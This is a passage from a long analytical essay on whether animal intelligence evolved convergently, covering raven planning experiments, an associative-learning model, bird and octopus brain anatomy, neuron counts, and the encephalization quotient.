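The most disputed claim concerns planning. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) concluded in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* that ravens plan about as well as apes and that the ability evolved independently in corvids. Earlier experiments had shown jays hiding food where they would need it the next morning, but sceptics thought this might be a specialised adaptation for storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested planning with tool use and bartering, since ravens don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

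Five ravens took part, four in each half of the experiment. They learned to get food from a box by using a particular stone, or from a person by handing over a token. They also learned that other objects were useless. The researchers then let each raven see the box, or the person asking for a token, without the stone or token it needed. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person returned 15 minutes later.

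Each raven chose the useful object the first time it faced the tray in each half of the experiment it took part in. Birds guessing among four objects would get all eight of these first choices right only about once in 65,000 attempts. In six of the eight cases, the raven went on to use the object. Across all trials, the ravens chose the stone 50 times out of 56 and the token 143 times out of 144. When the delay was 17 hours, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%.

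In another version, the tray also held a small treat. The ravens chose the stone or the token over the treat in about 74% of trials, though they always took the treat when the tray held nothing useful. When they could use the object straight away, they ignored the treat every time. Kabadayi and Osvath interpreted this difference as evidence that ravens consider how long they must wait for a reward. They also reported that the ravens did at least as well as apes in the tool tests and better than apes at bartering, and that monkeys had failed such tasks.

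Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected the same year that the ravens might simply have picked the object they associated with food. The token half is especially open to this objection because it began with 35 training trials. Osvath himself had already noted, with Persson in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), that extensive training on the object is traditionally incompatible with a test of planning because it leaves associative learning as a possible explanation.

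Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018 that ravens do plan flexibly. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in domains for which it has no predisposition. This definition doesn't require the animal to imagine the future, so it might meet the definition through associative learning alone.

### How associative learning could produce the same choices

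*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) turned the objection into a computer model. Associative learning means learning what goes with what, such as a sound with food or an action with its result. Its simplest form can't explain the ravens' choices, because picking a stone off a tray brings no immediate reward. Lind's model adds conditioned reinforcement, by which something that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. This is why an animal will work to hear a trainer's clicker.

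The model keeps two kinds of memory. One is the value of taking a certain action in a certain situation, *v*, such as picking up a token on seeing it. The other is the learned value of the situation itself, *w*. Each action leads to a new situation, and both values then move part of the way towards what that new situation is worth:

change in *v* = α × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = α × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

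Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a token, *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. When several actions are possible, the animal chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(β*v*), so it usually takes the most valuable action but sometimes tries another. A larger β makes it prefer the best action more strongly.

Lind set α at 0.2, β at 1, the value of good food at 6 and the starting value of every action at 1. Suppose a raven is learning to pick up a token and give it to a person. On the first trial, picking up the token leads only to a person, who has no value yet, so its value falls from 1 to 0.8. Giving the token to the person then brings food, which raises the person's learned value from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, picking up the token leads to a person worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.88. Later trials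 keep raising the person's value, and with it the value of picking up the token. If we ignore a small penalty that Lind attached to each action, picking up the token is worth about 3.1 after eight trials and almost 6, the value of the food, after 35.

Five unrewarded attempts with a useless object would lower its value to about 0.3. In a simplified version of the choice, a raven facing one trained object and three useless ones would take the trained one about 85% of the time after eight training trials and 99% after 35. The real ravens had much less training with the stone than with the token, and they chose the stone less reliably. Lind's full simulations, each with 500 animals, closely matched the real ravens' success with the token but underestimated their success with the stone. He suggests that the real birds benefited from a lifetime of handling objects around people.

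On this account, the ravens' first choices were correct because the useful object had already gained its value in training. The overnight delay matters little because these values are long-term memories. When the box or the person returns, it prompts the action the raven learned to take there. The raven also appears to show self-control because it chooses a token with a value of nearly 6 over a treat with a value of 2. The perfect scores when the ravens could use the object immediately also have an ordinary explanation, since every correct choice could then lead directly to food. Kabadayi and Osvath also ran that test last, when the birds had had the most practice.

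When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement (*w*) from the model, the simulated ravens never learned to prefer the useful object and took the treat more and more often. Kabadayi and Osvath were therefore right that simple habits couldn't explain their results, but conditioned reinforcement explains most of them. It doesn't explain why the real ravens took the treat over the token in about 27% of trials, which the simulated ravens almost never did.

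The same settings reproduced the main results of a 2006 experiment in which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had bonobos and orangutans choose tools for use up to 14 hours later. The apes did worse than the ravens, and so did the simulated apes, because they had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The ravens' apparent superiority may therefore be due more to how people trained them than to their cognitive abilities.

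The model did worst on a control that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning. Two new apes got a reward for bringing back the right tool, without having to use it, and they brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. If apes carried tools only because tools had become rewarding, these two should have done better. Lind thinks the connection between tool and reward was too unclear for the apes to learn. That is possible, but it makes the control hard to interpret as evidence for or against conditioning.

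### What Lind's model leaves open

Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning. His model doesn't show that the ravens weren't planning, and it has no step for keeping the object safe during the delay. The real ravens hid their objects, much as they hide food. They may just hide anything valuable, but then the experiment relied partly on the food-storing adaptation that Kabadayi and Osvath wanted to avoid.

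If the task requires only conditioned reinforcement, as Lind argues, then monkeys, rats and pigeons should all pass after similar training, because conditioned reinforcement is widespread. Yet monkeys have failed comparable tasks, and Osvath and Persson describe an earlier study in which chimpanzees failed to save tokens for a later exchange despite extensive training. These studies differed from the raven experiment in many ways, so they don't refute Lind. Giving pigeons exactly the same training and tests as the ravens would be much more informative.

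Another approach is to train an animal on two tools and see whether it takes the one it will need. Markus Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, two of the critics of the raven study, did this with New Caledonian crows in 2020. The crows saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for the device they had seen, even when the objects included a tool that had been useful before. A general preference for rewarded objects can't explain this. But the crows might have learned to treat each device as a signal for its own tool, and other researchers objected in 2021 that the test shared problems with earlier ones.

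*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes crows that used one tool to fetch another. Their behaviour didn't fit a simple routine of probing at random, first for tools and then for food, but they made mistakes that an animal that understood each task perfectly would have avoided. The researchers thought that a learned chain of actions might be enough to explain sequential tool use, and that such tool use did not justify claims of analogical reasoning.

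### What would have converged

If conditioned reinforcement explains the behaviour of both crows and apes, the resemblance may not be convergence. Lind points out that most vertebrates and invertebrates can learn in both of the ways that his model combines. The last common ancestor of crows and apes presumably could too, in which case both lines inherited the ability. The ravens' success would then be no evidence of how hard it was to evolve anything after the bird and mammal lines split. Their behaviour would also be very different from human foresight, because people imagine different outcomes and rearrange what they know when they plan, and Lind's model has no mechanism for either.

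A more optimistic reading is that simple, ancient learning rules become powerful when an animal has more memory and explores more. Lind notes that computer programs based on related rules have beaten people at chess and Go. If so, evolution might have needed no new mechanism to get from an early reptile to an ape. But the evidence for this would come from the programs, not from crows, and the programs also search through possible future moves, which Lind's model cannot do.

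Some bird behaviour doesn't depend on learned associations. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reviews experiments in which chicks with no prior experience moved away from a goal to get round a barrier, and worked out which of two screens could be hiding an object. But chickens are only distantly related to crows, and few people consider them especially intelligent. These abilities may be common to birds, so they can't show what evolved specifically in crows.

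### Number, shape and inference

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Andreas Nieder's laboratory in Tübingen, where Diana Liao and colleagues reported in 2024 that three carrion crows had learned to make between one and four calls on cue. The sound of the first call partly predicted how many would follow, which suggests that a crow decides how many calls to make before it starts.

In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues showed two crows sets of six shapes and rewarded them for pecking the odd one out. With four-sided figures, the crows did better when the other five were regular, like squares, than when they were irregular. Baboons had shown no such effect in a similar test by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues in 2021. However, two crows are a small sample, and both had already had a lot of practice at finding odd shapes. Balakhonov and Rose mention that corvids have also outperformed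 monkeys at learning to judge whether two things are the same or different.

The evidence for inference is weaker. Melissa Johnston and colleagues (2023) taught two crows that nine symbols brought food with probabilities ranging from 10% to 90%. The crows then chose the better of two symbols, and still did so a month later. This shows impressive memory but not necessarily inference, because a crow that had stored a value for each symbol, as the animals in Lind's model do, would make much the same choices.

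### How corvid cognition develops

Young corvids acquire some of these abilities very quickly. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse et al., 2026) reviewed 47 studies of 16 species. Of the 33 that tracked changes with age, 20 found improvement, and the rest found decline, stability or no pattern. The best-studied ability is object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. The psychologist Jean Piaget divided its development in children into six stages, which take about two years. At the last stage, a child can find an object even after someone has moved it while it was hidden.

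Several corvids reach that stage, as do some parrots and great apes. Pika and colleagues cite ages of about 7 weeks for Eurasian jays, 13 for carrion crows and 14 for ravens. Their own ravens did as well on the test battery at 4 months as at 16, so whatever the battery measures had developed by 4 months. The chimpanzees in the original study were ten years old on average, but they might have done just as well when younger.

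Comparing how skills develop could also help show how corvids and apes came to be similar. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, recommend this as a way to distinguish convergence from parallel evolution, in which two lineages modify the same inherited structures in similar ways. If corvids and apes evolved in parallel, both may have depended on the same lucky feature of their common ancestor. Pika and colleagues cite a comparison of two bird and eleven mammal species in which ravens developed much faster than the others but in a broadly similar pattern. That might reflect shared ancestry, but some abilities have to come before others in any animal, since a bird that can't find a hidden object can't find one that has moved while hidden.

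### Whether similar scores mean similar minds

Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that an animal's thinking can't be separated from how it senses, moves and explores. Psychologists, they argue, treat thinking as a separate stage between sensing and acting, so that a crow and an ape could have the same mental ability despite their different eyes and limbs. Most of these comparisons rest on that assumption. If Barton and Barrett are right, planning in a crow and in an ape would be different things, even if both animals passed the same test.

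Some of their evidence comes from human babies, who often fail the test MacLean gave to animals, in which they must search for a moved object. A baby who fails can pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up. Neither change should matter if the test measured only whether the baby had a concept of the hidden object. They also cite an experiment in which people performed sleight of hand for three species of monkey. How the monkeys' expectations misled them depended partly on whether they had opposable thumbs.

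Barton and Barrett also think that psychologists look for human abilities in other animals because they start from humans. For example, people call crows feathered apes, but nobody calls apes wingless crows. Osvath and colleagues agree that cognition depends on the body, and that looking for similar skills in other species might ultimately be anthropocentric. But they still treat the similarity between corvids and apes as a reasonable working hypothesis.

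The experiments with babies are good evidence that failing a test doesn't prove an ability is missing, but weaker evidence that mental abilities can't be separated from the body at all. A baby has to remember where the object went and control its reach to pass, so a change that affects either could change the result. But Barton and Barrett are right that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar cause, and Lind's model is a good example of why. Barton and Barrett also accept that behaviour has converged, and that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods separately evolved complex, centralised brains. They dispute what the lineages have in common more than whether evolution repeated itself.

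### How similar crows need to be

Defenders of convergence can reply that corvids match primates on many different tests. Associative learning may explain the planning results, but it doesn't by itself explain how a crow remembers several colours that keep changing, or why it does better with regular shapes. The range of results makes it less likely that crows have only a collection of unrelated tricks, but it offers little protection against errors that affect all the tests. Most of the tests involve a few hand-raised birds, and researchers may be more likely to publish successes than failures. Seed and colleagues mention that all 76 experimental studies of social learning in birds had positive results, which suggests that some failures went unreported.

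They can also reply that the argument from selection effects requires only similar capability, not the same mechanism. Bats and birds have very different wings, but they still show that flight wasn't extraordinarily hard for vertebrates to evolve. If crows solve the same problems as apes by different means, then at least two ways of solving them have evolved, and there may well be others. A difference in mechanism would also strengthen the case that crows evolved the ability independently.

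This reply answers much of Barton and Barrett's criticism, but it doesn't fully establish premise 4, because the mechanism still matters if some ways of solving an ape's problems are much easier to extend than others.

The earlier example with invented numbers gave a 0.46 probability that some other vertebrate lineage would succeed if evolution was easy. We can use this to estimate roughly how strong the behavioural evidence is. In tests of planning, there might be a 30% chance that some lineage would pass without having the relevant ability. The ravens' success would then be only about twice as likely if there was no hard step after the bird and mammal lines split as it would be if there was one. For working memory and the perception of number and shape, a 5% chance seems fairer, and the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Neither ratio shows that a crow's abilities could have developed further.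 That depends partly on how its brain works and on whether a larger brain of the same kind could do more.

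## Brain anatomy and cell types: whether evolution found the same design

A crow that passes a test designed for apes may still have a brain that could never have led to human-level intelligence. A brain that works like ours is more likely to have had that potential, so comparing brains helps. But if crows and apes inherited the same design from a common ancestor, crows are no evidence of how hard that design was to evolve. The most useful finding would be two brains that work alike but evolved separately, and recent studies of birds come fairly close to that.

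### Layers and clusters

The neocortex is a sheet of tissue covering a mammal's brain. Its neurons lie in six layers, and signals take a standard route through them. Layer 4 receives signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to layers 2 and 3. Those layers combine the information and pass the results to layers 5 and 6, which send them out of the cortex.

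Birds have no neocortex. Most of their pallium is a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), where neurons form clusters instead of layers. A second clustered structure, the hyperpallium, lies above it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, this anatomy led neuroanatomists a century ago to think that birds acted mostly by reflex.

In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the circuits of the pigeon's brain and found that those in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) resembled those in the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, another combines them and a third sends the results elsewhere. In 1969 Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. Some later genetic evidence fits that view. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in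 the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) describes types of neuron in the chicken pallium that express genes specific to particular layers of the mammalian neocortex.

Luis Puelles reached the opposite conclusion a few decades later by studying embryos. In his model, the embryonic pallium has four parts: medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral. The neocortex grows mainly from the dorsal part, and the DVR grows from the lateral and ventral parts. In mammals, the ventral part mostly produces areas for smell and part of the amygdala, which is important for emotion. Puelles therefore thought the neocortex and the DVR had evolved independently. The hyperpallium does grow from the dorsal part, so by position it is the bird's counterpart of the neocortex.

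*Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* (2013) discusses a possible compromise between these views, in which some sensory pathways ended in the ventral pallium of the common ancestor and early mammals redirected them into the growing neocortex. Birds and mammals would then have inherited the same pathways, but the pathways would end in different places.

If Karten was right, crows and primates inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, where it could have arisen by rare luck. Crows would then be evidence only about what evolved later, mainly the enlargement of the pallium. If Puelles was right, they are also evidence that such a circuit could evolve more than once.

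### How chicks, geckos and mice build the circuit

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies of this question. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when each part of the circuit forms by injecting embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. The chemical marks the neurons that form around the time of the injection.

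In a mouse's neocortex, the output neurons form early, the input neurons of layer 4 come later, and the neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form stay out of the main circuit. The chick's hyperpallium follows no such order, since neurons that formed on day 6 and on day 8 both ended up in all three parts of its circuit. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, but in the chick's DVR it takes at least two stem cells in different places.

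Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also used single-cell RNA sequencing, which shows which genes are active in each cell. They pooled 3,123 early-formed neurons from each of the two species, and a program sorted them into groups by gene activity. Six groups consisted of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. In four of these, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. Neither species made up that large a share of any of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire.

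They conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a circuit two species inherited from a common ancestor would form in much the same way in both. They support the assumption with the cerebellum, whose circuits form in the same order in several reptiles, birds and mammals. But the way a circuit develops can change while the finished circuit stays the same, and they accept that their methods can't definitively rule out inheritance.

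The gecko's DVR forms in the same order as the chick's, but in the circuit above it, the output neurons form first, as they do in the mouse. Perhaps the common ancestor already had that upper circuit, mammals expanded it into the neocortex, and birds rebuilt it. The evidence for this is weak because the gecko results come from only eight embryos, with no statistical tests.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the growth of both circuits as networks with random connections, adding neurons at the rates they had measured. The two networks ended up with similar spontaneous activity. They suggest that the need to work efficiently pushed birds and mammals towards the same circuit. The simulation only weakly supports this, because the researchers looked for connection strengths that gave similar activity, and real circuits aren't wired at random once they mature.

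### Similar neurons with different origins

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues recorded gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and 142,429 from chick embryos, then compared the cell types with those of lizards and mice. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus matched well across the three animals, but most of those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged.

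The remaining matches were often unexpected. The mesopallium, a part of the DVR that combines information, most resembled the deep layers of the neocortex and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the neocortex. Yet many of those deep-layer neurons have a different job, sending signals to the thalamus.

Zaremba and colleagues' most surprising result is that, in adult chickens, several cell types in the hyperpallium are almost indistinguishable from those in the nidopallium, the largest part of the DVR. The two regions grow from separate parts of the embryo, and shortly before hatching they still consist mostly of different cell types. Zaremba and colleagues think the great increase in sensory input after hatching completes the shift to similar cell types.

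This weakens any argument for shared ancestry based on adult neurons alone, since similar neurons can clearly have different origins. But it shouldn't count as another independent success. Both regions have the same genome, so they can end up using the same genes much more easily than two species that had to evolve those genes separately.

The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell. Enhancers can keep their function even after their sequences have changed too much to line up between species. Hecker and colleagues therefore trained separate deep learning models for chickens, mice and humans to recognise a cell's type from its enhancers. They then gave each model DNA from the other species.

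Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells matched almost one to one between birds and mammals, but excitatory neurons matched much more loosely. Neurons in the mesopallium again resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex, while one type in the nidopallium and hyperpallium resembled neurons in layers 2 and 3 and in an area for smell. Hecker and colleagues tested this by attaching a chicken enhancer to a gene for a fluorescent protein and putting it into mouse brains. The protein appeared in layers 2 and 3 and in the smell area, as the models had predicted. A second enhancer produced a faint glow in the deep layers, as predicted, but also a strong glow in the hippocampus and thalamus, which the method itself may have caused.

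These matches fit neither Karten's proposal, which is based on circuits, nor Puelles's, which is based on embryonic regions. Hecker and colleagues propose that the common ancestor of mammals and birds already had the enhancer patterns, and that the two groups later used them in different neurons.

Experts disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of the vertebrate brain, thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks the findings are closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks and geckos, says both were right. The disagreement is partly about what two circuits must have in common to count as the same. The developmental evidence matters most for judging how hard the circuits were to evolve, and it favours Puelles.

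Marco Grillo, a co-author of the chick and gecko study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Birds and bats both inherited the forelimb, and birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium with stem cells, a hippocampus and inhibitory neurons. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that even lampreys, jawless fish that branched off very early in vertebrate history, have similar inhibitory neurons. If evolving those neurons was the unlikely step, crows and apes both inherited the result.

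All three studies used chickens, so they don't show that intelligence evolved twice, despite the title of the Quanta article. They concern circuits that process what an animal sees, hears and feels, and chickens and geckos both have these circuits. Since the DVR forms in the same order in both, its circuit probably evolved long before crows did. Crows' cleverness must come from something that chickens lack. The DVR is still good evidence that a neocortex-like circuit was not extremely hard to evolve from an early pallium.

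### How small brains hold so many neurons

Part of the answer is the number of neurons. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues estimated this number in 28 bird species. They dissolved brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted a sample. The table compares some of their results with similar counts for primates. In these primates, most of the pallium is neocortex.

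| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | 1.9 g | 0.48 billion | 0.23 billion |
| Rook | 8 g | 1.5 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Marmoset | 8 g | 0.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
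| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 400 g | About 28 billion (estimated) | About 7 billion |
| Human | About 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

A raven has about as many neurons in its pallium as a capuchin monkey, whose brain is almost four times as heavy, and a macaw has slightly more than a rhesus monkey. One reason is that bird neurons are small and densely packed, so songbirds and parrots have on average about twice as many as a primate with a brain of the same weight. The other is that clever birds have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. The share is 55% in the raven and 61% in the macaw, compared with 27% in the rhesus monkey and 19% in humans, most of whose neurons are in the cerebellum.

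Güntürkün told Quanta that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Neuron numbers explain only part of this similarity. Ravens and macaws have about as many neurons as monkeys, but a chimpanzee has about six times as many neurons in its pallium as a raven. Either ravens make better use of their neurons or the tests don't measure everything chimpanzees can do. The second explanation is quite plausible, since monkeys have also done about as well as apes on the test battery that researchers adapted for ravens.

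The location of neurons also matters. Felix Ströckens and colleagues found in 2022 that ostriches have about as many neurons in the pallium as corvids, but that corvids have twice as many in the mesopallium and nidopallium, the areas that combine information. Ostriches aren't known for being especially clever, so the total alone is a poor guide to intelligence. The result fits the idea that corvids became clever by enlarging particular parts of a brain plan that all birds share.

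The enlarged parts also seem to work somewhat like a primate's. In 2014 Lena Veit, Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded from single neurons at the back of the nidopallium while crows briefly remembered a picture. Many of the neurons kept firing after the picture had gone, in a way that depended on which picture it was. Neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the neocortex, behave similarly. The two areas grow from different parts of the embryo, so the same solution probably evolved separately here too.

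### The octopus's brain and arms

An octopus has no pallium, so its brain is a much stronger test of whether a different design can work. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) divides the octopus nervous system into three parts. The eight arms hold about 350 million neurons, the two optic lobes behind the eyes hold 120 to 180 million, and the central brain holds 45 to 50 million. The arms therefore hold 60% to 68% of all these neurons.

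Comparing the octopus's total of about 500 million neurons with counts for mammals can be misleading, because most of the octopus's neurons are in its arms, while the mammal counts leave out neurons in the body. *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* (Deryckere and Seuntjens, 2018) points out that the octopus's total is seven times the number in a mouse's brain and comparable to the number in a marmoset's. But the octopus's central brain has fewer neurons than a mouse's brain, and even with the optic lobes it has about as many as a rat's. That is still enormous for a mollusc, since the sea slug *Aplysia* has only about 10,000 neurons.

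An octopus's arms control much of their own movement. A severed arm can still grasp with its suckers and pull away from a needle, and electrical stimulation makes it reach almost as it would on a living octopus. The brain seems to choose an action and leave the details to the arm. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, whereas a single human optic nerve has about a million. Carls-Diamante describes experiments in which stimulating the brain's highest movement centres never moved one arm alone, which suggests that these centres contain no map of the body like the one in our cortex.

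The vertical lobe, a folded structure at the top of the octopus brain, is the part most relevant to learning. When experimenters remove tissue from it, an octopus has trouble doing with one eye what it learned to do with the other, and the trouble gets worse as they remove more. Deryckere and Seuntjens compare the lobe's folds and columns of cells to the primate cortex, but its wiring is very different.

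Flavie Bidel and colleagues published a partial wiring diagram of the octopus's vertical lobe in 2023. They cut a small piece of the lobe into very thin slices, photographed these with an electron microscope and traced the connections between cells. They estimate that about 1.8 million fibres enter the lobe, which has about 25 million cells. About 89% of these cells are of a simple type that receives input from only one fibre, so each fibre connects to about 12 of them. These connections grow stronger with use and are probably where the octopus stores memories.

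A second, much rarer type of cell makes up 1.6% of the lobe. It collects signals from many fibres and simple cells and appears to inhibit the output when overall activity is high. Both types pass signals to a much smaller number of large output cells.

Insects use a similar layout in their mushroom bodies. In a fruit fly, about 2,000 small cells in each half of the brain receive signals, mostly about smells, from far fewer input neurons and pass them to a few dozen types of output neuron. The hippocampus also begins by spreading its input over more cells. This makes similar experiences easier to tell apart, so an animal can learn to approach one and avoid the other.

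The details differ, however. Each small cell in the fly combines about six or seven inputs, so it can respond to a particular mixture, while a simple cell in the octopus passes on a single input. In one part of the hippocampus, cells send many signals to one another, which may help an animal recall a whole event from a fragment. But Bidel and colleagues found that signals in the octopus's vertical lobe travel mainly from input to output. These differences suggest that octopuses evolved much of their learning circuit separately, even if the common ancestor had a small learning centre.

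The rarer cells in the vertical lobe seem to give octopuses their own source of inhibition, separate from the inhibitory neurons that all vertebrates share. If neural circuits need inhibition to stay stable, this is some evidence that vertebrates weren't unusually lucky to inherit those neurons. But octopuses and vertebrates inherited many of the same chemical signals, so it isn't evidence that inhibition itself was easy to evolve.

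### Whether a crow's or an octopus's brain could go further

Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with chess programs suggests that these brains might be dead ends, which further evolution could not improve much. Nobody can test this directly, but a dead end should have recognisable causes. Extra neurons might use too much energy, signals might take too long to cross a larger brain, or the circuits might lack something that harder problems require.

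A very rough estimate suggests that a bird could have as many neurons as a human without needing an absurdly large head. A raven's brain is 7.6 times as heavy as a starling's but has only 4.5 times as many neurons, so neurons become less densely packed as bird brains grow. If that trend continued, a bird would need a brain of about 2 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, so the bird would have lost its advantage in packing. The estimate depends on only two species and extends the trend to a brain more than a hundred times the size of a raven's.

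Birds might even have an advantage in energy use. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured how much sugar the brains of awake pigeons used, and found that a pigeon's neuron needs about a third as much as a typical mammal's. If this stayed true in a much larger bird brain, that brain would be easier to fuel than ours. It might not stay true, because larger brains need longer fibres, which take energy to run. Flying birds also can't carry heavy heads, but that limit comes from flight rather than from how their brain circuits work.

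Birds' forebrain neurons are grouped in clusters rather than spread in a sheet like the mammalian neocortex. A mammal can enlarge its neocortex by adding more of the same layered tissue and folding it, with long-distance fibres running underneath. Clusters keep neighbouring neurons close together, which is efficient in a small brain, but nobody knows how well they would work at a hundred times the size. A large-brained bird with long connections and good reasoning would be strong evidence that clusters can work at larger sizes. The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird, but it doesn't fit that description.

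Sending signals quickly over long distances is harder for octopuses than for vertebrates, because octopuses lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in many vertebrate nerve fibres. In a fibre without myelin, speed increases only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as wide, with 16 times the cross-sectional area. A fibre with myelin needs to be only twice as wide, with four times the area. A much larger octopus brain would therefore have to be slow, full of thick fibres, or split into parts that work mostly by themselves, as the octopus's arms already do.

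Signals in the vertical lobe flow forward and seem to loop back little, which could be another limit. This looping, called recurrence, is on Nejad Kourki's list of transitions. It lets a brain keep working on a problem after the input has stopped, which planning probably requires. A learning system without it might be excellent at deciding whether to attack a crab and useless for tasks that take longer. But Bidel and colleagues examined only a small part of one lobe, and the octopus could have loops elsewhere. Finding them would considerably weaken this objection.

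Life span is a weaker reason to call the octopus a dead end, because it can evolve without any change to the design of the brain. A common octopus lives only a year or two, so it has little time to benefit from what it learns. But researchers watched a deep-sea octopus guard the same eggs for 53 months, longer than a common octopus's entire life. Parrots can live for decades, so birds don't have this problem.

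Crow brains look much more capable of evolving further than octopus brains do. A crow's brain has the same three-part circuit as ours, similar neurons for short-term memory and no obvious barrier to growth. Except perhaps for the layered sheet, it is hard to see what would have let a monkey-like brain develop further but not a crow-like one. An octopus's brain has at least two features that might have stopped it from developing further, and no one has shown that it could have done so despite them.

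Another reply to Shulman and Bostrom is that if mammals, birds and octopuses each evolved a different design for a clever brain, there are probably many more such designs, and some of them should be extendable to human level. This is reasonable but weaker than it seems. Suppose one clever design in ten can be extended. A planet where one design evolves then has a 10% chance of getting an extendable one, and a planet where three evolve independently has a 27% chance. If only one design in a million can be extended, evolving three raises the chance to just three in a million.

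The existence of several brain designs is therefore good evidence that clever brains are common, but not that extendable ones are. Our own design could be extended, but that isn't evidence that extendable designs are common, because observers would find the same of their own brains however rare such designs were.

The similarity between birds and mammals is a better argument. If a crow's circuit works much like ours, whatever made ours extendable is probably not a rare feature that only mammals evolved. But both could have inherited it from early vertebrates. Shulman's worry that a lucky ancestor had an unusually extendable nervous system fits the bird evidence well, since both lines enlarged the same pallium. Of the animals considered here, only the octopus could be evidence against a lucky step in early vertebrates, but its brain is also the one most likely to be impossible to extend much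 further.

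## Fossils and cross-species statistics: how often large brains arose, and when

Studies of living animals can't show when large brains evolved, and they tend to leave out the many lineages whose brains stayed small. Fossils help with both problems. In mammals and birds the brain nearly fills the skull cavity, so the cavity in a fossil skull shows the brain's rough size and shape. Researchers scan the skull and build a digital model of the cavity, called an endocast.

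### The encephalization quotient

Big animals have big brains largely because they have big bodies. To correct for this, the psychologist Harry Jerison popularised the encephalization quotient (EQ) in 1973:

EQ = actual brain mass / expected brain mass

expected brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*

Researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the logarithms of brain and body mass in a reference group, such as mammals. *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) gives *b* as about 0.6 for vertebrates, so an animal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. A mammal with an EQ of 2 has a brain twice as heavy as that of a typical mammal of its size.

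One fault of the quotient is that it rises when the body shrinks, even if the brain doesn't change. If *b* is 0.6, halving body mass raises EQ by about 50%. When toothed whales first became large-brained for their size, their bodies shrank substantially while their brains grew more moderately (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007, *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*). The highest known EQ in the elephant group, about 4, belongs to an extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily.

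A species' relative brain size also depends on which brain-body line it is measured against. Ksepka and colleagues found that the slope, *b*, ranges from about 0.47 in waterfowl to 0.72 in swifts and hummingbirds. A single line for all birds makes hornbills' brains look larger than they should, because hornbills are big members of a group with a steep slope. EQs for a crow and an ape, each calculated from its own reference group, are not on the same scale.

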